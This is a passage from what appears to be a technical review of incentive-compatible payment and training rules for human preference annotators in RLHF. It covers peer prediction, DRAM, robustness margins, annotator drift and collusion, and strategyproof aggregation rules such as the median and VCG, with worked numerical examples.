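A change in the responses can also move a forecast toward the edge of the ambiguity set or past it, even if the annotators are as accurate as before. If A becomes the better response 60% of the time instead of half, annotators who are 90% accurate will choose it 58% of the time, and a forecast made before reading the responses moves by 0.08. At 65% the forecast moves by 0.12, which is outside the set.

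*The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) had already proved a result of this kind. If the designer knows a distribution in which every combination of signals is possible and different signals lead to different beliefs, some payment rule keeps annotators honest under every distribution close enough to it. Han and colleagues add a way to calculate how close the distribution must be and what the guarantee costs. They stress that this doesn't contradict the result that no payment rule can cover every distribution, because their guarantee holds only within a limited radius.

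Zhao and colleagues show that the same margin protects against annotators who lie without regard to their pay. If the designer scores Ana against the average of 100 peers, a radius of 0.106 ensures that honesty remains her best strategy even if ten of those peers report whatever they like. But errors in the assumed probabilities also use up some of this margin. If everyone's accuracy has already fallen to 85%, the guarantee holds only if no more than about three of the 100 peers report arbitrarily.

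### What the margin costs

A larger margin requires larger payments, so κ rises with δ and the radius grows ever more slowly. The following figures again apply the program to the example:

| Radius | Paid for a match | Deducted for a mismatch | Average cost of an honest report | Lowest accuracy covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.156 | $0.156 | $0.10 | 90% |
| 0.01 | $0.16 | $0.17 | $0.103 | 89.4% |
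| 0.05 | $0.21 | $0.27 | $0.127 | 86.7% |
| 0.10 | $0.54 | $0.89 | $0.28 | 83.2% |
| 0.106 | $0.73 | $1.27 | $0.37 | 82.7% |
| 0.12 | $8.13 | $15.63 | $3.85 | 81.6% |

A radius of 0.05 costs less than three cents extra, but 0.12 costs $3.75 extra, and no payments of this form can raise the radius above about 0.121. A designer who assumes 90% accuracy therefore can't use the theorem to guarantee honesty at 80% accuracy, whatever the budget.

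Han and colleagues give a general formula for the extra cost, which covers any number of answers. The cost is roughly proportional to the radius when the radius is small, and grows without limit as the radius approaches a threshold. The formula is more conservative than solving the program directly. In the example, it gives a threshold of 0.032, while the direct solution gives 0.121. For a radius of 0.01, it gives a margin of 1.8 cents when 0.3 cents would be enough.

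The deductions are also a practical problem. Jurca and Faltings allowed only payments of zero or more because, they argued, most online forums can't fine their users. Adding $1.27 to every payment in the 0.106 rule removes the fines, so a match pays $2 and a mismatch pays nothing. Annotators still do best by reading, but an honest report now costs $1.64 on average, and someone who clicks at random earns an average of $1 per comparison.

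### From verified answers to learned payments

So far the designer has needed a good initial estimate. DRAM gets one from a *warm-start phase*, in which an outside expert supplies the correct answer to each comparison and the designer pays an annotator a fixed amount for matching it. Every comparison in this phase is therefore a golden question. In the 90% example, 25 cents per correct answer is enough to make reading at least as good for the annotator as clicking without reading.

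The main phase consists of *epochs*. At the start of each one, the designer does the following for each annotator:

1. Assign a reference annotator, whose reports will determine the payments.
2. Use all past reports to estimate how often the reference gives each answer, both overall and after each report by the annotator.
3. Calculate how far these estimates could plausibly be from the truth, and make that distance the radius of the ambiguity set.
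4. Find payments with a safety margin large enough for that radius, and keep them fixed until the epoch ends.

Each epoch doubles the total number of comparisons. The estimation error shrinks with the square root of that number, so the radius falls by a factor of about 1.4 each epoch, and the margin shrinks with it.

Suppose two 90% accurate annotators judge a million comparisons and the designer accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that the guarantee fails at some point. Han and colleagues' formulas then call for about 50,000 verified comparisons, followed by five epochs:

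| Comparisons | Radius | Margin | Average cost of an honest report | Lowest accuracy at which reading pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 0.015 | 3.7 cents | 13.7 cents | 85.5% |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 0.011 | 2.1 cents | 12.1 cents | 87.0% |
| 200,000 to 400,000 | 0.008 | 1.3 cents | 11.3 cents | 87.9% |
| 400,000 to 800,000 | 0.005 | 0.8 cents | 10.8 cents | 88.6% |
| 800,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.5 cents | 10.5 cents | 89.0% |

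The last column gives the level to which both annotators' accuracy could fall during the epoch before reading earned them less than it cost. This level rises with more data because the designer then leaves a smaller safety margin.

Schoenebeck (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, had already treated payment design as a learning problem. There, honesty is approximately the best choice if the learned scoring function is close enough to an ideal one. Han and colleagues aim for a stricter guarantee that, with high probability, honesty is exactly the best choice in every round, including rounds when the designer is still learning.

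An extension called DRAM+ lets the designer replace simple frequencies with any estimation method that has a bound on its total variation error. For example, if the designer has good reason to think that all annotators make errors in a similar way, a method that uses this could reach small margins sooner. It also doesn't matter if reports arrive late or in batches, because the payments change only between epochs.

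### How quickly can the payments fall?

Han and colleagues measure cost by *regret*, the total amount the designer pays above the cost of reading. With N annotators and T comparisons, and a chance of failure of at most ε, they prove that the expected regret is at most of order

N √T log(N log T / ε).

Making the project four times as long therefore roughly doubles the total overpayment and halves the overpayment per report. In the example, the total is nearly $11,000 per annotator over the five epochs, or about 11% of the cost of reading.

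They also prove that no other method can do fundamentally better. Any payment rule that keeps annotators honest with high probability must, for some pool, overpay by at least an amount proportional to N√T. The proof uses two pools that are hard to tell apart. In both pools, Ben says A whenever Ana finds B better. When she finds A better, his chance of saying A is slightly below one half in the first pool and slightly above it in the second. Payments close to the minimum for one pool either break a constraint in the other or overpay there. If the two chances differ by a small amount g, the designer needs on the order of 1/g² comparisons to tell which pool it is. After T comparisons, the designer still can't detect differences smaller than about 1/√T, so the payments must stay high enough to allow for them. An overpayment of about 1/√T on each of T comparisons adds up to about √T.

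Han and colleagues then simulated three annotators who were right 68%, 70% and 72% of the time on a task with three possible answers. They did 1,000 runs of a million rounds each. Reading cost each annotator 0.3 per round, and each verified answer cost 3. The warm-start phase took roughly 100,000 rounds, so verification alone cost around 300,000, a third of the 900,000 needed to cover the annotators' effort over the whole run. After this phase, the overpayment per round fell with each new epoch, as the theory predicts.

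Honesty was the best strategy in every epoch of every run, beating the best alternative by at least 0.074. But the researchers set the simulated annotators to be honest whatever the payments were, so a bad payment rule could not have led to false reports and worse estimates. They used the true probabilities to check afterwards whether honesty had been the best strategy. They also calculated the settings from the annotators' true accuracy, which a real designer wouldn't know. The simulation confirms that the formulas work when their assumptions hold exactly, and the wide gap suggests that the margins are larger than they need to be, as Han and colleagues note.

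### A start that needs correct answers

Although Han and colleagues describe the designer as having no initial knowledge, the designer has to supply several facts before DRAM can run. These include a lower limit on how often each answer occurs and a threshold that depends on how informative the annotators' signals are. The length of the warm-start phase is very sensitive to this threshold. In the example, the formula gives about 50,000 verified comparisons if annotators are right 90% of the time, about 157,000 at 80%, and nearly 800,000 at 70%, which would be most of the project. Solving the payment program directly and using half the true limit of 0.121 as the threshold would reduce the figure for 90% accuracy to about 3,500.

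A fixed payment for matching the verified answer doesn't always keep annotators honest either. Han and colleagues assume that annotators are much more likely to reach a conclusion when it is correct than when it isn't. How much more likely they must be depends on the frequency of the most common correct answer divided by that of the rarest. In the 0.9 pool from earlier, this ratio is nine, but annotators who are right 80% of the time are only four times as likely to find B better when it is as when it isn't. When Ana finds B better, she still gives A a 69% chance of being the verified answer, so she says A. Shuffling the responses would remove this problem by making the two answers equally common.

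Shuffling doesn't help when there is no correct answer. An expert can check which of two programs runs, but not which of two condolence letters has the better tone. If the designer treats one expert's taste as the truth, annotators have a reason to imitate that expert, and the estimates will describe how often imitators agree.

### Learning frequencies is not learning beliefs

DRAM estimates how often annotators' reports agree. Whether Ana answers honestly depends on how often she *thinks* they agree, which is why the theorem about the cost of robustness requires her belief to lie in the ambiguity set. This makes no difference if she knows the true frequencies. But suppose she is right 90% of the time and thinks Ben is right only 75% of the time, when he is as accurate as she is. She then expects to match him on 70% of comparisons instead of 82%. Under the payments of the last epoch in the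 table, she expects reading to earn 6.4 cents when it would really earn 10.5. She therefore clicks at random or leaves, and more data about Ben's reports would only make the designer more confident in payments that don't get her to read.

Annotators might learn from experience to report honestly. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* studies annotators who adjust their strategy to their past payments, and proves that they all converge to honest reporting under Correlated Agreement if their learning method belongs to a certain family. That result applies to a fixed payment rule, whereas under DRAM the payments change too. A designer who pays annotators while they are still experimenting will also collect the reports they make during that time, some of which may be dishonest.

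DRAM also does not remove the uninformative equilibria. If every annotator always reports A, each earns 15.6 cents per comparison under the cheapest rule. Zhao and colleagues prove that a small enough group of colluders cannot gain by lying if each member relies only on their own signal. But if members share their signals, one of them can read the responses and the others can copy the answer. They also show that when a scheme of this type rewards agreement, a group that shares signals can do at least as well by all giving the same report, even when its members reached different conclusions.

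### Annotators who think ahead or dislike risk

Han and colleagues assume that annotators care only about their payment in the current round. This assumption would matter little if the payment rule were fixed, but DRAM uses an annotator's reports to set her future payments, so an annotator who also cares about later rounds can profit by looking worse than she is.

Suppose Ana reverses one in eight of her answers during the 50,000 warm-start comparisons. Her accuracy appears to be 80%, and at 25 cents per correct answer she gives up about $1,250. Ben is honest, so the designer estimates that their answers match 74% of the time and raises her payments to make reading worthwhile at that match rate. She then reports honestly, matches Ben 82% of the time, and earns 13.3 cents per comparison in the first epoch instead of 10 cents, ignoring safety margins. Later epochs dilute the false reports but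 never remove them from the estimate. By the end of the project she has earned about $6,000 extra. The trick is unprofitable only if the designer offers more than about $1.20 per correct answer in the warm-start phase.

A designer could set Ana's payments from other annotators' data, which she can't influence, but would then have to assume that her signals relate to Ben's in the same way theirs do. A stronger definition of honesty would also rule out the trick. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) concerns participants who jointly train a model and can distort the updates they send. Under its definition of approximate incentive compatibility, no sequence of actions may earn a participant a total of more than ε above what they would earn by being honest throughout the process. Han and colleagues prove nothing comparable for annotators.

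They also assume that annotators are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they care only about average pay. Zhang and colleagues avoid this assumption. In the symmetrical example, disliking risk gives Ana no reason to lie, because an honest report is always the one most likely to match, but it may stop her from taking the work. Under the rule with a radius of 0.106, she loses $1.27 on 18% of comparisons to make 27 cents on average after her effort. At a radius of 0.12, a mismatch would cost her more than $15. Protecting against the designer's ignorance therefore makes the job riskier for annotators. In lopsided pools, a cautious annotator may also prefer a false report, as under the Peer Truth Serum.

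### When the annotators change mid-project

Han and colleagues assume in their proofs that the annotators' accuracy and the mix of comparisons stay the same throughout. They acknowledge that real annotators fluctuate, but argue that the rule still keeps them honest as long as the true probabilities remain in the current ambiguity set. That is correct, but the set shrinks with every epoch because the method assumes that old data are still valid.

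Suppose that after 400,000 comparisons the designer replaces the two annotators, who were right 90% of the time, with two who are right 80% of the time. In the next epoch a match pays 17.4 cents and a mismatch costs 19 cents. If the new annotators read the comparisons, they match on 68% of them and earn 5.7 cents per comparison on average, but the effort of reading is worth ten cents to them. They click at random instead, because that loses them less than a cent per comparison.

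If they are conscientious and read anyway, the estimates are still wrong. After 800,000 comparisons, half the pooled reports come from the old pair and half from the new pair, and the estimated chance of a match is 75%. The designer now believes this figure is accurate to within a radius of 0.004, but it is off by 0.07. Under the resulting payments, reading earns 7.5 cents, which is still too little. As new data arrive, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of comparisons, but the radius also shrinks, in inverse proportion to the square root of that total. The pooled estimate would need roughly 250 million comparisons to come back within its stated radius of the truth.

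If the new annotators click at random, their reports match half the time and the pooled estimate falls to 66%. The payments in the next epoch then happen to be large enough to make reading worthwhile, but by then the designer has collected 400,000 random labels. DRAM does not guarantee this recovery, because all its guarantees assume that the reports behind the estimates were honest.

If better annotators replace worse ones, honesty remains their best choice under the old payments, and the only harm is that the designer overpays.

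The simplest fix is to estimate from recent reports only. If the designer uses the latest 50,000 comparisons, the radius in the example stays at 0.015 and each report costs about 3.7 cents extra for as long as the project runs. Total overpayment then grows in proportion to the number of comparisons instead of its square root. Han and colleagues note that the designer can also widen the ambiguity set, at a higher cost. Neither option helps if the change is large enough to make annotators dishonest, because the recent reports are then false. When the designer knows the pool has changed, for instance because a new contractor has taken over, a fresh set of verified comparisons is safer.

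Often the change is gradual and unannounced. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looks at a dataset in which people each labelled 200 consecutive images. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but one annotator was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another was nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and then partly recovered. An annotator's accuracy can therefore drift within 200 labels, while the epochs in the example last at least 50,000 comparisons. Under the payments of the last epoch, if Ben's accuracy stays at 90%, Ana is better off not reading the comparisons once tiredness brings her accuracy below about 88%.

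The rate of matches may also fall because annotators are getting careless or because the responses have become harder to tell apart, and the rate alone doesn't show which. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses a similar problem in evaluation, where a language model judges another system's outputs. It develops statistical tests that separate a change in the judge from a change in the system. A designer could use similar tests to decide when to restart the estimates, although they don't give annotators a reason to be honest.

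No published extension of DRAM seems to cover a changing pool. The nearest recent result, in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026), is for a related problem in which an algorithm recommends actions to people who arrive one after another, and each decides whether to follow the recommendation. Following it is approximately a Bayes-Nash equilibrium even if people hold different priors, the designer knows none of those priors, and some people expect the rewards to change over time. However, each person must be sufficiently uncertain about when in the sequence they arrive. The people in that model choose whether to take advice, whereas annotators supply the information the designer learns from.

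The multi-task rules don't use pooled estimates. Kong's determinant mechanism calculates each payment from a single batch, so last month's annotators can't distort this month's pay. The stability that Aznag and colleagues assume has to last only for that batch, which can be as small as four comparisons, rather than for a million. A designer who expects frequent changes could use such a rule and accept its higher stakes, keeping DRAM for long projects with a settled workforce and answers that an expert can check.

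## What if annotators care about the model and not the pay?

A bonus of a few cents won't keep an annotator honest if they want the finished model to favor a particular side. The designer can instead use a *strategyproof* training rule, under which honest reporting is a dominant strategy for annotators who care about the resulting model. Their beliefs about one another then don't matter, so the designer doesn't need to know their priors, or even whether they share one.

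### Exaggerating to move an average

In a made-up example, a designer has to decide how often a model adds warnings to its answers, on a scale from −1 (as rarely as possible) to +1 (as often as possible). Each annotator's benefit is a personal weight multiplied by the setting. Three annotators have weights of −0.2, −0.3 and +0.4. To get the highest total benefit, the designer can choose −1 if the average weight is negative and +1 if it is positive. The average here is about −0.03, so the designer chooses −1, and the total benefit is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1.

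If the third annotator claims a weight of +1.0, the average rises to +0.17 and the designer chooses +1. The third annotator then gains 0.4 instead of losing 0.4, while the total benefit falls to −0.1. Annotators can also exaggerate when they submit comparisons instead of weights. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator with a weight of +0.4 prefers a response at +1 to one at −1 in 69% of comparisons. If the annotator chooses it in 88% of them, the weight appears to be +1.0.

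A designer can prevent this by following the median weight. The median is −0.2 whether the third annotator claims +0.4, +1.0 or +100, so the setting stays at −1.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that annotators can manipulate two published training methods. In the paper's model, each annotator's benefit is a weighted sum of known features of the response, and the designer wants to maximize the average benefit. One of the methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each annotator's weights and maximizes a cautious estimate of the total benefit. Suppose response A scores 0.5 on each of two features, while response B scores 0.75 on the first and zero on the second. One annotator cares only about the first feature, and another only about the second. A gives them a total benefit of 1 and B gives them 0.75, so the designer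 picks A. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as the other annotator likes it, their weights for it cancel out and the designer picks B. The first annotator's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other's falls from 0.5 to zero.

The same pretence works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the benefit of the worst-off annotator. The pretence makes A look worthless to the liar, so the method avoids A.

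One strategic annotator can do far more damage than this. In a numerical version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' construction, nine annotators each get a benefit of almost 1 from response A and nothing from B. The tenth gets 0.01 from B and nothing from A. B has a feature nobody cares about, and it scores slightly higher on that feature than A does on the one the nine like. If the tenth annotator claims to value the irrelevant feature at 9, B narrowly wins, and the total benefit falls from about 9 to 0.01.

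Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would stop the tenth annotator, but it wouldn't stop the liar in the two-feature example, where B would still win by 0.53 to 0.50. Methods for learning from corrupted labels can limit the damage from a few bad answers, but they don't make honesty an annotator's best choice.

### The most a strategyproof rule can promise

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k annotators, no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest achievable total benefit. Collecting more comparisons doesn't raise this limit, because it holds even if the designer knows exactly what weights the annotators are reporting.

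The proof turns elections into training problems:

1. Take any election with k voters and at least three candidates. Treat each candidate as a possible response to a single prompt, and each voter as an annotator.
2. Give each annotator a benefit of 1 from their favourite response, just under 1 from their second favourite, and close to zero from the rest, in the order of their ranking.
3. Any training rule now also works as a voting rule, with the model's response as the winner. If annotators can't gain by misreporting their weights, voters can't gain by misreporting their rankings.
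4. Apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory. If a voting rule involves no chance, can elect at least three candidates and never rewards a lie, then it always elects the favourite of one fixed voter.

A strategyproof training rule must therefore either always follow one annotator's ranking or only ever choose between two fixed responses. Suppose it follows the first of ten annotators, whose favourite is A and whose close second is B. The other nine like B best and A least. The model gives A. If each annotator's benefit runs from 0 for their least favourite response to 1 for their favourite, A has a total benefit of 1, while B would have had almost 10. A rule limited to two responses can do even worse, because every annotator may rank both near the bottom.

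Choosing at random doesn't remove the limit. Allan Gibbard later proved that any strategyproof lottery is a mixture of rules that follow one voter's preferences and rules that choose between two fixed candidates. Suppose ten annotators have ten different favourites but share a second choice. A rule that follows one annotator never picks the shared choice. The rules that choose between two fixed responses can't cover every response that might have been the shared choice, so there is at least one such response that they almost never pick. The total is again about 1 when almost 10 was possible.

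This is a worst case, and it assumes that annotators could have any possible ranking. In the proof, each response also has a feature of its own, so a model can produce one response more often only by producing another less often.

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that the designer can adjust every feature independently. Formally, the average feature values that a model can achieve must form a *hyperrectangle*, a box in any number of dimensions. If the features are warnings and formality, the designer must be able to produce every combination of the two, including a casual model that gives many warnings. The assumption fails if, for example, one feature is brevity and another is detail.

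When it holds, the best model for any set of weights maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Suppose the designer takes the median weight for each feature separately, and an annotator has a positive weight for warnings. If the median is also positive, the annotator already has the best possible setting for warnings. If the median is negative, the annotator's weight is already above it, so reporting a higher weight doesn't move the median, and reporting a negative one could only lower it. An annotator who can report weights directly therefore never gains by lying.

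But the designer has to estimate the weights from comparisons, and the estimates contain errors. The algorithm, called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, takes these errors into account. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's answers most probable.) It works as follows:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that annotator's own comparisons.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, wide enough that all the regions contain the reported weights with high probability.
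3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks, and keep all the resulting medians.
4. Score every possible model by its benefit under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

In the warnings example, suppose each estimate is accurate to within 0.15. The median then lies between −0.35 and −0.05, so it is certainly negative and the designer still chooses −1. If the estimates are accurate only to within 0.25, the median lies between −0.45 and +0.05. A setting of −1 could now do slight harm and +1 could do more harm, so the algorithm chooses 0.

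In that situation an annotator can gain by lying. If the annotator with a weight of −0.2 claims −0.5, the whole range for the median becomes negative and the setting moves to −1, as that annotator wanted. The algorithm is therefore only approximately strategyproof. This lie exaggerates the weight without changing its sign, and Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration can't make the result worse for the group, because it only protects the sign from estimation error.

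### How much data the guarantee needs

Let n be the number of comparisons each annotator makes, d the number of features, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The most annotator i can gain by lying is, up to a constant factor,

κᵢ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n).

The possible gain halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. The coefficient κᵢ measures *coverage*, or how well the comparisons shown to annotator i reveal the value of every model the designer might choose. With one feature, κᵢ is 0.5 if the two responses in every comparison lie at opposite ends of the scale. If they differ in only one comparison in a hundred, κᵢ is 5, and the designer needs a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Annotators can't affect κᵢ, because it depends on the comparisons they receive and not on their answers.

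Guarantees for ordinary training usually require good coverage of only the best model. Here they require good coverage of all models, because a lie might produce any of them. If the designer accepts honesty as an approximate equilibrium, it is enough to cover the model that honest reports would produce.

A second bound limits how far the result falls short of the highest average benefit. Up to constants, the shortfall is at most

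√(d log(k/δ) / k) + k κ* √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where κ* measures coverage of the best model only, for the annotator whose data cover it worst. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of annotators. To keep it steady when the number of annotators doubles, each of them has to make about four times as many comparisons. The constants also hide a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible scores. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend both bounds to conversations of several turns, but their preprint has no experiments, so it doesn't show how many comparisons a real project would need.

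There is some reason to doubt the first term. If the third annotator's true weight for warnings is +0.9, the three weights add up to +0.4, so +1 is the better setting. But the median is still −0.2, so the designer chooses −1, which gives a total benefit of −0.4. With an odd number of annotators and accurate estimates, the median rule is a majority vote on each feature's direction. Because the vote ignores how strongly annotators feel, exaggerating doesn't help them, but a minority loses even when it has a lot at stake.

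Adding more annotators doesn't solve this. If a third of a large population holds each of these weights, the median stays at −0.2 and the average at +0.13, however many people the designer hires. The preprint's proof relies on a lemma that the median approaches the average as the number of annotators grows. The lemma covers a class of distributions that includes every bounded one, so this example contradicts it. It needs a further condition, such as weights spread symmetrically around their average. Without such a condition, the designer can't count on the first term shrinking to zero.

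The guarantee also covers only annotators who lie alone. Suppose each of three annotators has a weight of +1 for a different one of three features and −0.2 for the other two. Two of the three oppose each feature, so if everyone is honest, each annotator ends up with −0.6. If two of them agree to support each other's favourite, both end up with +1.0 and the third with −1.4. One person working under several accounts could also create a majority.

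### Voting on each answer

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) find strategyproof rules that don't require the designer to control each feature independently. They describe a deployed model by the choices it makes between pairs of responses, and let annotators vote on each choice. If more support for a response never makes the model less likely to give it, annotators can't gain by misreporting their preferences.

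One such rule picks an annotator at random for each choice and answers as that annotator would. The designer fixes everyone's chance of selection in advance, and annotators needn't know what it is. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the average result of this lottery, or come as close to it as the designer likes. In the warnings example, the rules compare as follows if all three annotators are honest:

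| Rule | Total benefit if the third weight is +0.4 | Total benefit if the third weight is +0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the average | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Follow the median | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Pick an annotator at random | +0.03 | −0.13 |

Random selection gives the minority some influence, so it does less harm than the median when the minority cares most. But it can still fall arbitrarily far short of the best total. It does worst when a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the opposite.

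Wojtowicz and colleagues examined how common such cases are in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Random selection lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit in all four. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in strength. But some of the 2,387 annotators who judged language model responses ended up worse off than they would have been with a model that chose at random.

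They also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels without recording who gave them, is strategyproof in the limiting case where annotators always choose the response they prefer, without any noise. The fitted model then gives each annotator the same average result as a vote on every choice, and annotators have no room to exaggerate their preferences. With realistic noise, they can exaggerate. In the warnings example with a third weight of +0.4, honest annotators choose the response at +1 over the one at −1 in 48% of all comparisons. If the third annotator always chooses the response at +1, the share rises to 59%.

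This result assumes that the deployed model reproduces those percentages and faces the same kinds of choices as in training. If a developer instead trained the model to maximize the fitted score, a change from 48% to 59% would completely reverse the model's choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that the designer receives annotators' preferences directly, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues account for errors in learning them from comparisons.

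### Charging for influence

Payments let a designer account for how strongly people feel. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which chooses the option with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their report causes the others.

Suppose each unit of benefit in the warnings example is worth $1,000. Having few warnings instead of many is worth $400 to the first annotator and $600 to the second. Having many instead of few is worth $1,800 to the third, whose weight is +0.9. This is more than the other two values combined, so the designer chooses many warnings. Without the third annotator, the designer would have chosen few, which is worth $1,000 in total to the other two. The third therefore pays $1,000 and is still $800 better off than with few warnings. The other two pay nothing, because removing either one would not change the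 choice.

Now suppose many warnings are worth only $800 to the third annotator. If everyone reports honestly, the outcome is few warnings. The third annotator could still get many warnings by claiming $1,800, but would pay $1,000 for something worth $800. When everyone is honest, the first two annotators do pay, because each of them changes the outcome. Without the first, the outcome would be many warnings, worth $800 to the other two, instead of few, worth $600 to them, so the first pays the $200 difference. By the same calculation, the second pays $400.

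Honesty is a dominant strategy because participants can't affect the price they face and can only choose whether to accept it. The designer makes the right choice in both cases, but the median rule gets the first one wrong.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts VCG to a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as departments of a firm or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model. The company maximizes the groups' total benefit minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without payments, a group that values every response, but not equally, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite.

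To prevent this, each group pays the amount by which its participation lowers the other groups' total value, compared with a model trained without that group. The penalty is included in the total for both models. Each group's dominant strategy is then to report its size and preferences honestly. For common penalties, including the usual KL penalty, Sun and colleagues prove that any other payment rule that makes honesty dominant differs from this one only by an amount that the group's own report can't change.

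If the reward models contain errors of up to ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by lying about its preferences. For ten people and an error of 0.02, the limit is 0.4, compared with a highest possible benefit of 10 for the group.

Calculating the payments takes a lot of compute, since each group requires another training run without it. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The company can reuse models saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee, because those models depend on the group's own report. Or it can stop the additional runs early, which keeps honest reporting a dominant strategy but may leave the company paying some of the groups.

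The researchers tested the mechanism with Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, and two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. To reduce training, the researchers trained one model for each goal and chose among blends of these models. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or exaggerating its difference from the other group, but the amount it had to pay rose by more than it gained. Honesty was best in every case they report, though they tried only these two kinds of lie.

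### Learning the price from comparisons

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) considers a setting where participants receive payments instead of making them. Its example is an electricity grid operator that pays households to shift their heating or cooling. Most households couldn't put a price on a colder room, but they can say which of two schedules they prefer. The operator estimates each household's costs from these comparisons and uses the estimates to calculate VCG payments. A buyer using VCG to purchase a service pays each participant what their contribution saves the others.

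After K comparisons per household, the most a household can gain by lying is, with high probability, of order

d √(log(1/δ) / K),

where d is now the number of features in a household's costs. As in the median algorithm, four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The operator chooses the comparisons to be as informative as possible, so the bound depends on d and not on the number of possible schedules. If the operator alternates between asking questions and using the answers over T rounds, the total gain from lying grows roughly as T to the power 2/3, so the average gain per round shrinks towards zero.

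In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons per household, the researchers tried four ways of misstating costs. The largest gain in any run was 0.03 under VCG, compared with 0.22 when the operator paid households their estimated costs.

Landolt and colleagues assume that the operator knows how consistently each household chooses. Without this knowledge, a household that is merely more decisive appears to face larger cost differences, because the operator can infer the strength of a preference from comparisons only by how consistent the choices are. With enough data, this error affects the median rule less, since the rule uses only the direction of each preference.

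### Influence as the reward

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use no payments at all. Annotators give the probability that one response is better than another, and the designer combines their answers in a weighted average. After customers have used the model, the designer sees which response they preferred and updates each annotator's weight:

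new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error).

The error is the distance between the annotator's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if A wins and 0 if not, and α sets how fast the weights change. Hao and Duan assume that annotators want as much total weight as possible. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so an honest probability gives the highest expected weight. An annotator who believes that A will win with probability 0.7 has an average squared error of 0.21 when reporting 0.7, and 0.30 when reporting 1. Hao and Duan recommend an α of about 0.12 for five annotators and 100 rounds. At that value, the honest annotator can expect to finish with about three times as much weight as one who reports 1.

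After T rounds, the designer's total error provably exceeds the best annotator's by an amount of order √T, so the average excess per round approaches zero. If the designer weights all annotators equally, it does not. In a simulation with five artificial annotators, the weights came to reflect each annotator's accuracy.

Hao and Duan also claim that the median is *not* truthful. This seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the two papers make different assumptions about what annotators want. Hao and Duan assume that annotators want the designer to select their own report as the median, and therefore report values near the one they expect to be in the middle. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators care about what the trained model does.

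The second assumption better fits an annotator with an agenda, who can exploit the reweighting. The last round's report affects the model but no later weight, so the annotator can exaggerate it without penalty. Someone who cares about a single topic could also build up weight with honest answers elsewhere, then use it to sway the model when that topic comes up. And because the scheme scores reports against customers' choices, it rewards accurate predictions of what customers like. An annotator who knows that customers' tastes differ from their own will report the customers' tastes.

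### Which schemes suit hired annotators?

Sun and colleagues' mechanism charges participants, which suits customers who commission a model together, but hired annotators expect to be paid and are unlikely to accept such charges. A designer could pay each annotator a fixed sum in advance and deduct the VCG charge from it, but the sum would have to cover the largest possible charge. In the warnings example, the designer would have to pay three people $1,000 each in advance to settle one feature.

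The mechanism of Landolt and colleagues pays participants to compensate them for living with the result. That makes sense for households with colder rooms, or perhaps for users of a shared model. But an annotator who will never use the model doesn't have to live with the result, and the payment doesn't account for the work of reading responses.

The median and voting rules fit better, because the designer can keep paying the usual fee. But the median rule requires the designer to know who gave each answer and to collect many comparisons from each person, which is difficult when annotators come and go. Hao and Duan's reweighting also works with a flat fee, but only if annotators value influence and customers' choices arrive soon after the annotation.

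Annotators who don't care about the model still need a payment to make them read carefully. Suppose the training rule makes honesty the best way to influence the model, and the payment rule makes it the best way to earn money when others are honest. Honesty is then an equilibrium for annotators who want both, but their best choice again depends on what they believe about the others. Payments for agreement also penalize annotators with minority tastes, and strategyproof training is most useful where tastes differ. When they do, the designer would do better to pay for correct answers to golden questions about checkable facts, and rely on the training rule to keep annotators honest on questions of taste.

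## Do the guarantees hold when language models with different priors supply the feedback?

A designer can't pay a language model, but can train it on the score that a payment rule would give. Golden questions are less useful here, because developers increasingly want feedback on problems that no available person or trusted model can solve. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) therefore adapt peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They use it to rank models and to produce training data, and they give a theorem for models with different priors.

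### Source, target and expert

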